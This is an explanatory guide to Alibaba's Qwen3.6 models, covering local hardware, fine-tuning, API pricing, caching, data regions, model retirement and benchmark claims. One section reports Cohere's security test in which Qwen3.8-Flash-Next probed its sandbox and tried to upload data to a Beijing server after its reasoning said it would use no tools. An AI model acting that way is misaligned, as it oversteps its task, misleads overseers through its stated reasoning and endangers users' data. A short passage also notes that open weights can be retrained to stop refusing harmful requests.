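On a single graphics card, the 27B model is the natural choice for quality. A 24 GB card holds the 4-bit version with a moderate context, and a 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090 can hold the recommended 128K tokens. The 35B-A3B model is a tighter fit on 24 GB, though its small cache helps. *JET* (2026) ran 35B-A3B entirely on an RTX 4090, a 24 GB card, and tested it on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 82.62% at 4.17 questions per second, while the older dense Qwen3.5-27B scored 85.09% at 2.21 per second. 35B-A3B was less than twice as fast, probably because multiple-choice questions involve a lot of reading and almost no writing.

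On many laptops, the processor and graphics unit share one pool of memory. This lets the laptops hold large models, but they usually read memory more slowly than graphics cards do. On a laptop that reads 150 GB per second, the 16.8 GB file limits the 27B model to about 9 tokens per second, while a comparable version of 35B-A3B could in theory reach 80, so 35B-A3B is often more practical on such machines. Willison expected the 27B model to run acceptably on a 32 GB machine, but the operating system and other programs also need some of that memory.

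A company server can handle many requests at once. It reads each weight once and applies it to the next token of dozens of replies, so its total output is far higher than one user could get. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) measured a total of 4,565 tokens per second for Qwen3.5-27B on four H100 cards. With eight cards, the total fell to 2,442 because the cards spent too long exchanging data. Qwen's example commands for the 27B model use eight cards, but eight are not required.

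However, each simultaneous request needs its own cache. Fifty programmers with 32,000 tokens each would need about 105 GB of cache for the 27B model and 33 GB for 35B-A3B, which is another reason 35B-A3B suits a busy server. For research on ending a model's work early, *GLOBE* (2026) ran 35B-A3B on four 80 GB A100 cards with a 200K-token window. The 16-bit weights take up less than a quarter of those 320 GB, which leaves most of the memory for caches.

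A site without internet access can run either model. Staff download the weights and the serving software elsewhere and carry them in on a disk. The models need no licence key or connection to Alibaba. A setup guide from the software company Quesma shows how to connect the 27B model to a coding agent such as OpenCode, which sends its requests to an address on the same computer instead of a cloud service. Web search won't work, and the model's training data includes nothing about software released since it was trained.

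### Fine-tuning

People with the weights can train a model further on their own examples, for instance to teach it an in-house programming language. Training needs much more memory than running the model, because the software must also store how to adjust each parameter. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 432 GB for the 27B model, so it needs a server with several data-centre cards.

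A fine-tuning method called LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. One large matrix in the 27B model's feed-forward network is 5,120 by 17,408, or about 89 million numbers. LoRA can represent a change to it as the product of two thin matrices, 5,120 by 16 and 16 by 17,408, which together have about 360,000 numbers, 0.4% as many. If the frozen weights are also stored at 4 bits, fine-tuning may fit on one large graphics card. Unsloth offers a program for fine-tuning Qwen3.6 models at home.

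### Letting someone else host the model

People without suitable hardware can use another company's hosted version, such as Microsoft's, or rent graphics cards and install the model on them. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* assumes $1.87 per hour for each H100, so its four-card server costs $7.48 per hour. At full load, a million tokens cost $0.46. The rent is the same however little the server is used, so at a tenth of that load a million tokens would cost about $4.60. A small team will therefore often pay less by using a provider that shares its machines among many customers.

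Such a provider sees the prompts, just as Alibaba does when it hosts a model, but the customer gains a choice of country and contract. Hosts may use different quantizations or shorter context windows, so two services that sell "Qwen3.6-27B" can give answers of different quality.

### Security, upkeep and safeguards

Users who run a model themselves take over work that a hosting company would otherwise do. They have to update the serving software, control who can reach it and decide what an agent may do with files and passwords. They also choose when to replace the model. In August 2026 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a successor of the same size, also under Apache 2.0. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, praised the model but complained about how long it reasons.

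A newer version may not be better for a given job. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, Qwen3.5-27B completed 98.7% of the tasks, Qwen3.6-27B 96.0% and Qwen3.8-27B 93.3%. The differences amount to a few tasks and may be due to chance. However, Qwen3.8 needed fewer tool calls, with a median of 8 compared with 13 to 15 for the other dense 27B models.

Open weights also weaken the developer's control over misuse. Developers train models to refuse some harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train them to stop refusing. A company that hosts a closed model can filter requests, suspend accounts and correct a fault for everyone at once, but Alibaba can do none of this for copies on other people's computers. An organisation that offers an open model to the public therefore needs its own filters and monitoring.

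### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

Running a model locally keeps prompts away from its developer only if nothing on the machine sends them out. On 26 October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a later open-weight model from Alibaba, had tried to upload a file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing during a security test.

Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that Cohere was running a Microsoft benchmark and had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string and checked whether the upload had worked. Just before this, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because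 Cohere's sandbox, an isolated test environment, had no outside connection.

Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. At that rate, a service with 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such attempts.

To look for a trigger, Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it write the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model used an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. This suggests that the model had learned such commands in training. The percentages don't show how often it would do this unprompted, since Cohere had supplied the start of the command.

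Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) reports that Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training, such as data from Alibaba's training environments that nobody had removed. A leftover seems more likely, since the uploads were rare and the test string was worthless, though that doesn't make the behaviour harmless. Reuters also notes that Cohere sells models that compete with Qwen. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* uses the incident to argue that running the weights inside a building doesn't guarantee that data stays there.

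Alibaba was not available for comment when Reuters asked outside business hours. A day later it had still made no statement and had not answered questions from two other news outlets, according to KIberblick (2026), a German AI news site. In November Alibaba announced new safety measures with its closed Qwen4-Max model, including removing training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, connects these measures to the scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. The measures she describes would not explain or prevent an unprompted upload.

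Cohere's finding concerns a Qwen3.8 model and is not evidence that either open Qwen3.6 model does the same, but the same precautions apply to all of them. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves. The model writes a command as text and the scaffold carries it out, so the user can block the command at that point. According to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese news site, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, warned that watching the model's reasoning would not have caught this attempt. The site also reports advice from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to give agents narrow permissions, have people supervise important operations and allow network connections only to approved destinations.

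## What does Alibaba's hosted service offer, at what price and for how long?

In April 2026 Alibaba sold access to Max-Preview, Plus and Flash through Model Studio. Flash was the hosted form of 35B-A3B. Max-Preview was the most expensive of the three, but it accepted only text, up to about 256,000 tokens. Plus and Flash also accepted images and video, and handled up to a million tokens.

In its April guide, Alibaba Cloud recommended Plus, not the flagship, for coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. For chatbots and document summaries, it suggested starting with Plus, then using Flash to cut costs once the customer was satisfied with the results.

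WaveSpeedAI, which resells access to models, lists Max-Preview's output limit as 65,536 tokens, or roughly 49,000 English words. It lists the input limit as 196,608 tokens, so a customer couldn't fill the whole context window with code.

Plus and Flash also come with tools that weights alone don't provide. According to Alibaba Cloud, Plus can search the web, return answers in a fixed format that a program can read, and call functions in the developer's software. Flash has the same features. Alibaba Cloud doesn't let customers fine-tune Flash, but anyone can fine-tune the downloadable version.

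Artificial Analysis found that Plus took 38 seconds to begin answering on Alibaba's API, compared with a median of about 15 seconds for similarly priced models.

### What Alibaba charged per token

| Model on Alibaba's API | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Longest request at this price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Preview | $1.30 | $7.80 | 128,000 input tokens |
| Plus | $0.50 | $3.00 | 256,000 |
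| Flash | $0.25 | $1.50 | 256,000 |
| 35B-A3B | $0.375 | $2.25 | 256,000 |
| 27B | $0.60 | $3.60 | 256,000 |

These prices, except Max-Preview's, are converted to dollars from the yuan prices for Singapore in Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* in late November 2026. Comparing the yuan price of Plus with the dollar price given by Artificial Analysis implies a rate of about 7.49 yuan to the dollar. The other Singapore prices are also neat dollar amounts at that rate, so Alibaba probably set them in dollars.

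The prices of Plus and Flash don't appear to have changed since April. In early April the reseller XAI Router listed Plus at 2 yuan for input and 12 for output, the same prices Alibaba charged in Beijing in November. Alibaba added the 27B model to the API only after releasing its weights, and the model's November price may differ from its first one.

Max-Preview is no longer on Alibaba's list, so the evidence for its price comes from resellers. LLM Gateway showed Alibaba's price as $1.30 and $7.80, and sold access at a 20% discount. MuleRouter listed the same prices for requests under 128,000 tokens and higher prices above that. APIYI's *Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Flash live (Aliyun official relay)* (2026) gives $1.28 and $7.68 as Alibaba's official rate. The small difference probably comes from currency conversion. APIYI's price for Flash matches the Beijing price in yuan, so its price for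 Max-Preview is probably also the Beijing price, about 9 and 54 yuan.

For coding agents, Max-Preview was cheaper than the flagship it followed. Alibaba charged $1.20 and $6 for Qwen3-Max in Singapore for requests of up to 32,000 tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* of 1 April. The price doubled to $2.40 and $12 for requests between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works on a real codebase.

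### Why did the open 27B model cost more than Plus?

On Alibaba's own service, the open 27B model costs 20% more per token than the closed Plus in Singapore and 50% more in Beijing. Alibaba gives no reason. The 27B model is dense, so each token takes a lot of computation, but the prices only loosely track computation. On short texts, the 27B model needs about nine times as many operations per token as 35B-A3B but costs only 1.6 times as much.

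Popularity may explain part of this pricing, because a busy model costs less per token to run and Plus probably has far more users on Model Studio than the 27B model. Alibaba may also want customers to choose its commercial models. The pricing of Flash and 35B-A3B suggests this, since they are the same model but 35B-A3B, the version sold under the open name, costs 50% more and has a shorter context window.

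The price of the hosted 27B model is therefore a poor guide to what the open weights cost to use elsewhere. Someone who wants a cheap model from Alibaba has little financial reason to choose the 27B model over Plus.

### The cost of one coding task

Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 40 steps. At each step it sends the model the conversation so far, including the files it has opened, and the model replies with the next command or edit. If the requests average 50,000 tokens and the replies 1,250, the agent uses 2 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens.

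The task costs $2.99 with Max-Preview, of which $2.60 is for input and $0.39 for output. It costs $1.15 with Plus, $1.38 with the 27B model and $0.58 with Flash. Input accounts for 87% of the cost in every case because the agent reads 40 times as many tokens as it writes, although each output token costs six times as much.

The bill can change a great deal with the way the agent works:

| Cost of the task | Max-Preview | Plus | Flash |
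|---|---|---|---|
| 40 short requests, no caching | $2.99 | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| The same, with 90% of input from an explicit cache | $0.95 | $0.37 | $0.18 |
| The same, no caching, four times as much output | $4.16 | $1.60 | $0.80 |
| Four requests of 500,000 tokens, no caching | Too long | $4.30 | $2.20 |

### Caching

Most of what a coding agent sends is text that it has sent before. Caching lets Alibaba keep the results of processing that text and charge less when the next request begins with the same words. Alibaba Cloud's *Context cache* describes two main kinds:

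- An implicit cache works automatically. Repeated text costs 20% of the normal input price when the system finds it in the cache, but Alibaba doesn't guarantee that it will.
- An explicit cache guarantees the discount, but the developer has to mark what to store. Storing the text costs 125% of the normal price, and each later use costs 10%.

An explicit cache saves money the first time the agent reuses it. Storing text and reading it back once costs 135% of the price of sending it once, compared with 200% for sending it twice without a cache. In the example, if 1.8 million of the 2 million input tokens are repeats and the agent stores the other 200,000 as they arrive, input for Max-Preview falls from $2.60 to $0.56, making the flagship cheaper than Plus without caching.

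The stored text expires five minutes after it was last used, according to a later edition of the guide, Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache*. An agent that works without stopping therefore keeps its cache, but if the programmer takes ten minutes to check an edit, Alibaba charges to store everything again on the next request. The discount also requires at least 1,024 tokens of matching text.

Alibaba Cloud also charges half price for batch requests on models that support them. The customer submits many requests together and collects the results later, which suits a job such as writing descriptions for 10,000 functions overnight. Batch processing is a poor fit for an agent, which needs each reply before it can take the next step. Customers can't combine the batch and cache discounts.

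### Long requests

Alibaba sets the price per token according to a request's total input. For Plus in Singapore, requests with up to 256,000 input tokens cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens. Above 256,000, the prices rise to $2.00 and $6.00 and apply to every token in the request, not just those over the threshold. The input therefore costs about $0.13 for a request with 256,000 input tokens and about $0.51 for one with 257,000.

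This makes the million-token window expensive to use. If a programmer loads 500,000 tokens of code into Plus and asks four questions, the input is again 2 million tokens, but the bill is $4.30 instead of $1.15. That is more than the flagship costs for the same number of tokens in short requests. A developer would often do better to let the agent find and send only the relevant files. The long window is still worth paying for when the model needs all the material in one request, and Max-Preview couldn't take a request of that length.

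### How much the model writes

Alibaba bills the model's reasoning as output, at the same price as the answer. If the model reasons for 5,000 tokens before writing a ten-line fix, most of the charge is for the reasoning. In the example, quadrupling the output adds $1.17 to the bill for Max-Preview and $0.45 for Plus.

The price of a finished job therefore depends on how many tokens it takes as well as the price per token. Max-Preview costs 2.6 times as much as Plus for both input and output, so it is cheaper only if it finishes with less than 38% as many tokens. That could happen on a hard bug, if Plus repeats the same steps without progress or a programmer has to restart it, but it would be unusual on an easy one. The 27B model can't be cheaper than Plus on this task, however short its output, because its input alone costs $1.20, which is more than Plus's total for input and output.

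### Compatibility with OpenAI and Anthropic

Alibaba Cloud accepts API requests in two formats that many programs already use, those of the American AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. A request format defines details such as how to mark which part of a conversation came from the user. Alibaba Cloud's sample code for Max-Preview uses OpenAI's Python library and changes three settings, which are the server address, the key that identifies the customer, and the name of the model.

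Alibaba Cloud also gives instructions for connecting OpenCode, a coding agent, through the Anthropic format. OpenCode then marks text for the explicit cache automatically, so its users can get the larger discount without writing code.

A few things don't carry over. Developers have to pass `enable_thinking` and `preserve_thinking` as settings outside the standard OpenAI format, and Alibaba returns the reasoning in a separate field. Because the models behave differently, a prompt that a team has adjusted over months for one model may work less well on another, even if the request goes through without an error.

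Compatibility also makes it easier to leave Alibaba. Popular programs for running the open models support the OpenAI format, as Unsloth explains in the guide distributed with its copy of the 27B model. A team can start with Flash, download 35B-A3B later and point its software at its own server. It would have to replace Alibaba's web search and cache discounts, but it could keep most of its code.

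Alibaba Cloud's *Regions and service deployment scopes* recommends sending requests to an address specific to each customer's workspace, where a request can run for up to an hour. The limit is ten minutes on the older shared addresses, which Alibaba used in its sample code for Max-Preview. Alibaba promises 99.9% availability on both kinds of address, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime a month.

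### Where the data goes

Alibaba stores prompts and replies in the region the customer chooses, such as Beijing, Singapore or Virginia. It may process them elsewhere, because a separate setting, the deployment scope, determines which countries' computers may run the model.

| Deployment scope | Where Alibaba stores data | Where the model may run | Qwen3.6 models on offer, November 2026 | Price of Plus, per million input tokens |
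|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Beijing | Mainland China | Plus, Flash, 35B-A3B, 27B | 2 yuan |
| International | Singapore | Anywhere except mainland China | Plus, Flash, 35B-A3B, 27B | 3.75 yuan |
| US | Virginia | United States | Flash | Not offered |
| Global | Virginia | Anywhere | Plus, Flash, 35B-A3B | 2 yuan |

Alibaba Cloud's *Select region and deployment mode*, dated January 2026, lists the locations. Alibaba offers Plus in Virginia only with the Global scope, which allows processing anywhere, so an American company that chooses Virginia can't be sure its code will stay out of mainland China. Singapore is safer for that company because the International scope excludes mainland China, but it costs nearly twice as much.

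Customers who need processing to stay within the United States can use Flash, at the Singapore price. By November Alibaba had added regions in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Hong Kong, but it offered the Qwen3.6 models there only with the Global scope. A company that has to keep all processing inside the European Union therefore couldn't use any of these models through Alibaba.

Alibaba says it encrypts data in transit and that computers outside the chosen region hold prompts only while they process them. It makes customers responsible for checking that sending data across borders is legal, which a hospital or bank would have to do before sending any prompts.

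In every region, though, Alibaba's systems still receive the text, and the customer has to trust the company to handle it as promised.

### How long Alibaba keeps a model running

Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* divides hosted models into stable ones, which it recommends for products in daily use, and previews, which it offers for testing and feedback. Any model with "preview" in its name counts as a preview. Alibaba updates previews more often, so a preview's answers may change from month to month under the same name.

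| Step | Stable model | Preview model |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba announces the retirement; new users lose access | Three months before the end | 14 days before the end |
| Alibaba stops new purchases | 30 days after the announcement | No separate step |
| Requests to the model fail | Three months after the announcement | 14 days after the announcement |

After the announcement, Alibaba may also gradually lower the number of requests a customer can send. It notifies recent users by email, text or a message on the platform, and advises them to test the replacement before switching. Fourteen days is a short time for a company with a coding agent in its product to choose a new model, rerun its tests, adjust its prompts and release the change.

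In August 2025, Alibaba Cloud's *Model deprecation* promised 30 days' notice before retiring dated versions, the fixed releases that developers use when they don't want a model to change. The current policy counts dated versions as stable and gives three months' notice. Even so, a replacement can be out of date by the deadline. Alibaba Cloud's *Service Upgrade*, a notice about older models, recommended moving to Qwen3.6 but warned that the company would keep releasing better models before the old ones shut down.

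### The disappearance of Max-Preview

Alibaba announced Max-Preview on 20 April and said its API was "coming soon". APIYI was selling access by 27 April. By late November, Alibaba's price list no longer included Max-Preview, though it still included the preview of its successor, Qwen3.7-Max. Artificial Analysis showed no price for Max-Preview either.

Artificial Analysis also marks Max-Preview as "deprecated", but that is weak evidence that the model was retired, since Plus has the same label and Alibaba still sells it. The missing price is stronger evidence, because Alibaba's policy is to remove a model's documentation when it ends the service. Alibaba has therefore most likely retired Max-Preview. The exact date is unclear because Alibaba lists groups of models that it retired on 13 May, 30 May and 10 October 2026 without naming the models in each group. Customers had at most about seven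 months to use the flagship.

The successor, Qwen3.7-Max, cost more for most coding work. It had a million-token window and cost $2.50 for input and $7.50 for output, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Without caching, the example task would cost $5.38, 80% more than with Max-Preview. Output was slightly cheaper, but it makes up little of the bill. In November, Alibaba charged about 42% less for Qwen4-Max than for Qwen3.7-Max in Singapore, which would bring the same task to a little over $3.

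Alibaba can't retire the open models in the same way, since downloaded copies keep working. A downloaded model also doesn't change, so a team that has tested it doesn't have to test it again unless the team changes its own software. After Alibaba shut the service down, a company that had built its product on Flash could keep using the same weights, but one that had built on Max-Preview had to find another model.

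## Did Qwen3.6-Max-Preview lead six coding benchmarks?

Max-Preview came first on six coding benchmarks, but only among the models Alibaba chose for the comparison. Other developers had published higher scores on two of the six, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, by the time Alibaba announced the model on 20 April 2026. Two of the other four are Alibaba's own tests.

### What Alibaba claimed

In its announcement, Alibaba Cloud wrote that Max-Preview "achieves the top score on six major coding benchmarks", with "substantial gains over its predecessor", Plus. It put the scores in a chart and gave only some of the gains over Plus in the text.

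| Benchmark | What the model has to do | How it is scored | Gain over Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Fix or extend a real codebase | Automatic tests | 0.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete a job at a command line | Automatic tests | 3.8 points |
| SkillsBench | Do a task with the help of supplied instructions | Automatic tests | 9.9 points |
| SciCode | Write code for a scientific problem | Automatic tests | 6.3 points |
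| QwenClawBench | Carry out typical requests to a personal agent | Alibaba's own method | Not stated |
| QwenWebBench | Build web pages, games and graphics | Ratings by an AI judge | About 56 rating points |

Alibaba left SWE-bench Pro out of its list of gains. Max-Preview scored 57.3% on it, and Plus had scored 56.6%, according to a post on DEV Community, a site for programmers. The difference is about five of the benchmark's 731 tasks, which is too small to call "substantial".

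Alibaba advertised a 5-point gain on NL2Repo, which tests whether a model can write a whole code repository from a description, but did not include it among the six benchmarks. Presumably another model in the chart scored higher on NL2Repo. Alibaba also did not claim first place on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual or Claw-Eval, which it used to test other Qwen3.6 models.

### How the six benchmarks work

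Scale AI, an American data company, built SWE-bench Pro from real software projects. The model receives a project's code and a description of a bug or missing feature, then explores and edits the files. The grading software then runs tests to check that the requested change works and that the edit hasn't broken anything else. The model solves a task only if all the tests pass, and its score is the share of tasks it solves. The public set has 731 tasks, according to Wombatech, a website that compares benchmark results.

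Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives the model 89 tasks at the command line of an isolated computer, such as compiling an old program, repairing a server or recovering lost data. Automatic tests then check the machine's final state, so the model can use any method. Alibaba averages the scores of five runs.

SkillsBench tests how well an agent uses "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of work. For example, an agent correcting a financial spreadsheet might get a folder explaining how to edit such files without damaging the formulas.

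SciCode consists of research-level problems that scientists chose from physics, mathematics, chemistry, biology and materials science. According to the research group Epoch AI, each problem is divided into smaller ones, which the model must solve in Python. A simulation of heat flow, for example, might need one function to set the starting temperatures and another to advance them by a second. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test independently, reports the share of these smaller problems that the model solves. A model that scores 47% may therefore solve a much smaller share of the full problems. If a problem had four parts and the model had an independent 47% chance on each, it would solve the whole problem only about 5% of the time.

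QwenClawBench takes its name from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Alibaba Cloud says the tasks follow the distribution of real users' requests, but it doesn't explain in its test notes how it grades the tasks.

QwenWebBench covers seven kinds of work, including web design, games, animation and data visualisation, with prompts in English and Chinese. Software displays what the model has built, and a second AI model judges both the code and its appearance. Alibaba turns the judgements into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of comparisons that model A wins against model B is

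$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 56 points means that a model should win about 58% of the time.

### Which models were missing?

Alibaba compared Max-Preview with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and with GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Programmers on Hacker News objected to these choices the same day. One found it odd that Alibaba had used no OpenAI model. Another accepted that Opus 4.7 was too new to include, but pointed out that Opus 4.6 had been out for some time.

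By 20 April, developers had published these scores for their own models:

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 64.3% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 58.6% | 66.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 58.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 57.7% | About 75% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | Alibaba | 57.3% | 65.4% |

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2.6 on the same day as Max-Preview, so Alibaba could hardly have included it in its comparison. On SWE-bench Pro, Alibaba's closed flagship was slightly behind both Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, whose weights are public.

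Kimi was also cheaper, at $0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, according to one of the Hacker News commenters. At those prices, the 40-step bug fix that would cost $2.99 with Max-Preview would cost $2.10 with Kimi if both used the same number of tokens.

Opus 4.6 and Max-Preview both scored 65.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to Build Fast with AI, a company that teaches developers to use AI. If Alibaba had included Opus 4.6 in its chart, Max-Preview would have tied for first place on that benchmark.

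Alibaba's claim was about the top score, so it needed to compare Max-Preview with the strongest available rivals. A reasonable argument for keeping Opus 4.5 is that it let readers compare results across the Qwen3.6 generation. Alibaba had already used it in the comparison for Plus, and used it again for the 27B model two days after Max-Preview.

### Which gaps are larger than chance?

Many of the differences in the table are too small to establish an order. Kimi K2.6 leads Max-Preview on SWE-bench Pro by 1.3 percentage points, or nine to ten of the 731 tasks. Suppose the two models got different results on 150 tasks. Even if they were equally good, their totals would typically differ by around 12 tasks by chance, so a lead of ten is weak evidence that Kimi is better. The same applies to GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, whose leads are even smaller.

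Opus 4.7 is another matter. Its lead of 7 points is about 51 tasks, far more than chance would normally produce.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so each is worth 1.1 points. Opus 4.7 leads Max-Preview by the equivalent of fewer than four tasks, and Kimi leads it by little more than one. Running the test five times reduces the luck in individual attempts, but a model can still benefit because the 89 tasks happen to suit it. By a simple estimate, the margin of error from the choice of tasks is about 10 points in either direction. The uncertainty about the difference between two models is smaller when both do the same tasks, but hardly small enough to separate Max-Preview from Kimi.

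GPT-5.4's lead of nearly ten points is more substantial, though testers obtained that score with different scaffolds from the one Alibaba used.

Max-Preview was roughly level with several leading models on these two benchmarks, and clearly behind Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Its 1.9-point lead over GLM-5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is also weak evidence that it is the better model, because the difference is less than two tasks.

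### Different scaffolds and corrected tasks

Developers also test their models with different scaffolds, the software that lets a model open files and run tests. The scaffold determines which tools the model has, how much of a long error message reaches it and what happens when it makes an invalid request. A model that fills its context window by reading too many files may fail a task that it would solve with a better scaffold.

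The team that runs the SWE-bench tests, on which SWE-bench Pro is modelled, addresses this with a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, with a command line and no special tools. This makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models themselves.

Alibaba instead used an internal scaffold with a command line and file-editing tools for its SWE-bench tests of Plus, 35B-A3B and 27B. Alibaba Cloud wrote in the announcement of 35B-A3B that it had also corrected "some problematic tasks" in the public set of SWE-bench Pro and tested all the compared models on the corrected version.

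Correcting tasks can be sensible. Suppose a task asks for a function to export data, but its tests only accept a function called `export_csv`, a name that isn't in the description. A model could write good code and still fail. Correcting the task makes the test fairer, and using the corrected version for every model makes Alibaba's internal comparison fairer too.

But changing the tasks makes Alibaba's result harder to compare with anyone else's. If Alibaba repaired 20 practically impossible tasks and Max-Preview then solved half of them, the model's score would rise by 1.4 points, about the gap between Max-Preview and Kimi. In its notes, Alibaba doesn't say which tasks it changed or how much the changes affected the scores.

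The Max-Preview announcement has no such notes, but Alibaba very likely used the same method. Its notes for Plus, released 18 days before Max-Preview, and for the 27B model, released two days after, are nearly identical. The Terminal-Bench scores are also consistent, since adding the advertised gain of 3.8 points to Plus's 61.6% gives exactly Max-Preview's 65.4%.

Differences in testing method may be enough to reverse the order of GLM-5.1 and Max-Preview on SWE-bench Pro. Z.ai reported 58.4% for GLM-5.1, but Max-Preview came first in Alibaba's chart with 57.3%, so Alibaba must have given GLM-5.1 a score at least 1.1 points lower than Z.ai did.

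Other companies' tests support this. Scale AI measured GPT-5.4 at 59.1% with its standard scaffold, according to Wombatech, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition, the American maker of the coding agent Devin, reports trying to reproduce OpenAI's result for the older GPT-5.3-Codex with three scaffolds. Its best result, 54.0%, was slightly below OpenAI's figure.

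Cognition reported the best of three results for Claude Opus 4.6 and the best of two for GLM-5. This lets each model use scaffolding software that suits it, but favours models that get more attempts. A developer testing its own model has plenty of opportunity to find a suitable scaffold.

Wombatech attributes the spread between three headline scores on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, 59.1% and 47.1%, to differences in scaffolds and task sets, but the scores also come from three different models. Cases where two companies tested the same model suggest that scaffolds and task sets change a score by a few points at most. That could change Max-Preview's position relative to Kimi, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but probably wouldn't close the seven-point gap with Opus 4.7.

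### Time limits on Terminal-Bench

Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.0 results are easier to compare because the company used Terminus-2, a standard scaffold from the benchmark's developers. But the time and computing power available also affect the score. For the other Qwen3.6 models, Alibaba allowed three hours per task on a machine with 32 processor cores and 48 GB of memory.

A generous time limit helps a slow model. Max-Preview wrote about 34 tokens per second, according to Design for Online's *Qwen* (2026), a page that collects data on AI models. At that speed it could write about 370,000 tokens in three hours but only about 31,000 in 15 minutes. A model that reasons at length might therefore finish a job in Alibaba's test that it couldn't finish under a stricter limit.

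Customers also couldn't reproduce every setting. Alibaba allowed replies of up to 80,000 tokens in its tests of the other models, but its public API for Max-Preview limited them to 65,536. Few replies are likely to be that long, so the effect on the score is probably small.

### The comparison on SkillsBench

Among benchmarks that Alibaba didn't create, Max-Preview has its largest lead over Opus 4.5 on SkillsBench, at 10.3 points according to Build Fast with AI. Since Max-Preview scored 9.9 points higher than Plus, this would mean that Plus was already about level with Opus 4.5.

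However, when Alibaba published Plus's scores, it took Opus 4.5's score from the benchmark's official leaderboard, which covered 87 tasks. It ran the other models in the coding agent OpenCode on only 78 tasks, leaving out those that depended on outside online services.

The nine missing tasks could affect the comparison. A model that solved 44 of the 87 tasks would score 51%. On the remaining 78, it would score 56% if it had failed all nine missing tasks and 45% if it had solved them all. The different set of tasks could therefore account for perhaps half of a ten-point lead, but only if Opus 4.5 had failed every missing task, which is unlikely. Although the different scaffolds add to the uncertainty, Max-Preview probably beat Opus 4.5 on this benchmark.

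Alibaba may have tested Opus 4.5 again before it released Max-Preview. Alibaba Cloud's notes for the 27B model, which it also compared with Opus 4.5, no longer mention the official leaderboard and describe only the 78 tasks. But it may simply have reused the notes for 35B-A3B, which it had not compared with any Claude model on coding. Those notes still begin a line about another benchmark with "Others", although the earlier mention of Opus 4.5 is gone.

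### Alibaba's own benchmarks

A company can have good reasons to create its own benchmarks. Public ones may not cover what its customers do, and a model's training data may include the benchmark answers. Alibaba can also base QwenClawBench on requests from real users, which few outsiders could collect.

The disadvantage is that the same company chooses the tasks, writes the grading rules and develops one of the competitors. Even without cheating, it can gain an advantage over rivals that have never used the test. If its developers use QwenWebBench every week to decide which version of a model to keep, they will gradually select models that do well on it.

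Another problem with QwenWebBench is that its judge is an AI model. A model looking at an image of the page may reward an attractive layout and miss a button that does nothing, which a person might notice. AI judges can also favor work that resembles their own. In its notes, Alibaba doesn't name the judge model or report how often the model agreed with people.

Build Fast with AI gives Max-Preview a rating of 1558 and Opus 4.5 a rating of 1182. Under the Elo formula, Max-Preview would win about 90% of their comparisons. That is hard to believe, because 1182 would put Opus 4.5 below Gemma4-31B, an open-weight Google model with 31 billion parameters, for which Alibaba had published a rating of 1197 four days earlier. Either the figure is wrong or the judge's preferences are very different from those of most programmers.

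An error seems more likely, because the same article also confuses two scores on SWE-bench Pro. It reports that Max-Preview beat GLM-5.1 by 58.4% to 56.6%, but 58.4% is GLM-5.1's published score and 56.6% is Plus's. The size of Max-Preview's lead on QwenWebBench is therefore uncertain.

On 16 April Alibaba called QwenClawBench an internal benchmark and promised to publish it soon. By 22 April it had dropped both the label and the promise, which suggests that it had released the test, making it easier for outsiders to examine. QwenWebBench remained internal.

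### Independent tests of the flagship

Artificial Analysis ran Max-Preview on SciCode and on Terminal-Bench Hard, a different selection of command-line tasks. Design for Online lists its results:

| Independent result | Max-Preview | Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode | 46.9% | 40.7% | 6.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 43.9% | 43.9% | None |

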